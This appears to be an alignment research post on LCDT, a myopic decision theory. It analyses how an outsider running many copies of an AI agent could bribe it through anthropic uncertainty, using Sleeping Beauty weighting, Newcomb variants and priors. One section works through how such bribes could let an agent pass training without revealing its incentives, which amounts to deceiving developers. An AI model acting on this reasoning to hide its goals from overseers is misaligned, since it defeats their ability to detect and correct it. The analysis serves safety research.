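A commenter on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, crediting James Lucassen with the idea, described a more hostile use of copies. An outsider could run 1,000 copies of the LCDT agent and reward them for an action the outsider wants the original to take. A very simple program could check each copy's action and issue the reward. The commenter thought such a program surely wouldn't count as an agent, so LCDT would have no link to cut.

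The outsider might be a later AI system that has obtained the agent's program. The original agent only has to assign a high enough probability to being one of the copies. The outsider doesn't need to contact the original or have any power over it.

Better labels might not help, because the outsider benefits only from the agent's expectation of being rewarded, not from any particular reward. The woman who punished cheats to maintain her reputation was in the same position, and the procedure by Kenton and colleagues mistakenly classified her choice as a chance event. It could do the same here even if the outsider issued every reward itself.

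Suppose the agent gives a prior probability of 0.001 to a world that contains the original and 1,000 copies, and 0.999 to a world that contains only the original. One way to estimate its chance of being a copy is to weight each world by how many instances of the agent it holds:

Original alone: 0.999 × 1 = 0.999

Original and copies: 0.001 × 1,001 = 1.001

The copies account for 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 of the total weight of 2, so the agent's credence in being a copy is 0.5. If the agent doesn't weight each world by its number of instances, it keeps the probability of the second world at 0.001 and divides that equally among the 1,001 instances. Its credence in being a copy is then 0.001 × 1,000/1,001, or about 0.001.

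Let the rewarded action cost the original 1 unit of utility, and let each copy get B for taking it. An agent that cares about its own reward takes the action if

c × B > (1 − c) × 1

Any B above 1 is enough with weighting, but B has to be above 1,000 without it. The higher threshold is strong protection if the agent's utility can't exceed some modest limit, but weak protection if the reward is just a number in the outsider's computer.

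The commenter noted that this could also undo LCDT's success in the (N,M)-deception problem, where developers want the agent to defect during training. For example, with one node of each kind, an agent might assign probability 1/2 to being a copy and, if it is not a copy, probability 2/3 to being in training. Defecting gains it 4 in deployment and, under LCDT's calculation, nothing in training, so the expected gain is 1/2 × 1/3 × 4 = 2/3. If an outsider rewards each copy with more than 4/3 for cooperating, cooperation becomes the better choice, and the agent passes through training without revealing its incentives.

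### Whether to count the copies

Philosophers discuss this weighting through the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put a woman to sleep and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she forgets the first waking before the second. "Halfers" say that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of 1/2, while "thirders" say 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, about a third of the wakings would follow heads.

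In general, let p be the prior probability that the outsider runs N copies. The credence in being a copy is

pN / (1 + pN) with weighting

pN / (N + 1) without weighting

If the agent weights each possibility by the number of copies it contains, the outsider can bring the agent's probability of being simulated as close to 1 as it likes by running more copies. At p = 0.001, a million copies bring it to about 0.999. Without the weighting, this probability never rises above p.

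This sensitivity is the basis of an objection to weighting known as the Presumptuous Philosopher. Suppose the universe contains ten trillion intelligent species according to one theory, and ten according to another that is equally plausible. A philosopher who favours worlds with more observers becomes a trillion times more confident in the first theory than in the second, and hardly any experiment could change her mind. Neal (2006) argues that the case does not refute weighting, and he considers the arguments for 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty conclusive.

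Another problem for an agent that doesn't weight worlds is that its answer depends on which group it regards itself as a random member of. The figure of 0.001 assumes that the group contains only the agent and its copies. If the group also includes a million other AI systems, Neal's formulas bring the credence back to about 0.5. A random member of this larger group has about a one in a million chance of being an instance of the agent if there are no copies, but about a one in a thousand chance if there are. When the agent finds that it is an instance, it therefore has strong evidence that the copies exist.

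Weighting also has an advantage for CDT, because it makes the values of individual choices add up to the value judged in advance. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that tosses a coin and either simulates the agent or fills the opaque box at random, which makes it right 75% of the time. Judged in advance, always taking one box is worth $750,000 and always taking both is worth $251,000, a difference of $499,000. A thirder gives probability 1/3 to being the simulation, so under CDT the advantage of taking one box is about $332,667 per choice. There are 1.5 choices on average, so the total is about $499,000. A halfer gives probability 1/4 to being the simulation and gets $249,250 per choice, for a total of only about $373,900.

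The outsider benefits from the same agreement. If we count every copy's reward, a plan of always taking the rewarded action is worth 0.001 × 1,000 × B − 1 = B − 1 in advance. A weighting CDT agent therefore accepts the bribe exactly when the plan looks worthwhile in advance.

Neal's own rule in 2006 was to ask how likely each world is to contain someone with exactly one's own memories, rather than to count instances directly. If the copies' surroundings differ slightly and unpredictably, the world with copies is about 1,001 times as likely to contain any particular set of memories, so the credence in being a copy is again about 0.5. If all the instances are exactly identical, either world is certain to contain someone with those memories, so the credence stays near 0.001.

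Neal set aside universes so large that they probably contain exact duplicates of an observer, but a program is easy to duplicate exactly. In 2026, he asked whether two identical runs of an AI system would be two conscious beings or one, and what difference it would make if one run had barely perceptible changes in some colours. An outsider who wanted every copy to count separately could make such changes with very little effort.

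### Better priors

The commenter suggested giving the agent better beliefs, and thought that some models trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model slightly to reduce its errors, might already have them. Training does push models somewhat toward such beliefs. Arun discusses forecasters that choose their answers to get rewards from future AI systems, even on questions that will be settled before those systems take control. Such answers lose reward during training, so training may remove the reasoning behind them. But he adds that training may not be strict enough to remove it.

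An outsider could make the pressure very weak by rewarding an unusual answer to only one question in a million. A training run with 100,000 questions would then have about a 10% chance of including a question where the agent's reasoning affected its answer.

The required prior can also be extremely small. To keep a weighting agent's credence in being a copy below 1%, designers need a prior of at most about one in 100,000 if the outsider can run 1,000 copies, and about one in 100 billion if it can run a billion. A prior inversely proportional to the number of copies would always be small enough, but it would cancel the weighting.

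### A different decision theory

The commenter also suggested using a different decision theory, but didn't name one. Evidential decision theory doesn't look promising, because an agent that takes the rewarded action gets evidence that its copies take it too. Choosing the best plan in advance doesn't help either if the agent values the rewards of all its copies, since the plan is worthwhile whenever B is above 1.

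What the agent cares about may matter more. If it weights worlds by copies and the predictor and the reward program have no agent labels, CDT and LCDT give the same results:

| What the agent cares about | Newcomb's problem with one copy | The outsider's 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reward, whichever instance it is | Takes both boxes | Takes the rewarded action if B is above 1 |
| The original's results | Takes one box | Ignores the reward |

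An agent that cares only about the original's results is safe from this outsider, who can affect the original only by changing its choice. An imitator whose goal is to match HCH's answer is safe too, because no reward changes what HCH's answer would be. But a system trained on scores may instead have the goal of getting a high score, and the two goals produce the same answers whenever the developers' scoring is accurate.

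### Agents that never doubt which instance they are

Some researchers have proposed a deliberately limited decision theory under which an agent always thinks it knows which instance it is. The 1,000 copies would then have no influence on an agent that was sure it was the original.

One critic objected that an agent can also be sure that it is in a simulation. The agent would need to believe, more specifically, that humans created it and that no other intelligence had created or arranged those humans. The critic doubted that developers could shape an AI system's beliefs so precisely.

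What the agent believes also matters in the deception problem. An LCDT agent that is always sure it has been deployed defects at every node, even in training, which is what the developers want. If it is always sure it is in training, it is indifferent, and the developers may learn nothing from its behaviour.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that is sure it is the original takes both boxes. Its simulated copy is equally sure and does the same, so the original gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

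Under a related proposal, the agent plans with only the most probable model of the world. Without weighting, the world that holds only the original has probability 0.999, so the agent ignores the outsider. With weighting, the world with copies is slightly more probable, at 0.5005 to 0.4995, so the agent plans as if the outsider certainly existed and assigns probability 1,000/1,001 to being a copy. If the designers instead treat each instance as a separate possibility, the original in a world without copies has probability 0.4995 and every other instance has 0.0005, so the agent plans as that original and refuses the bribe.
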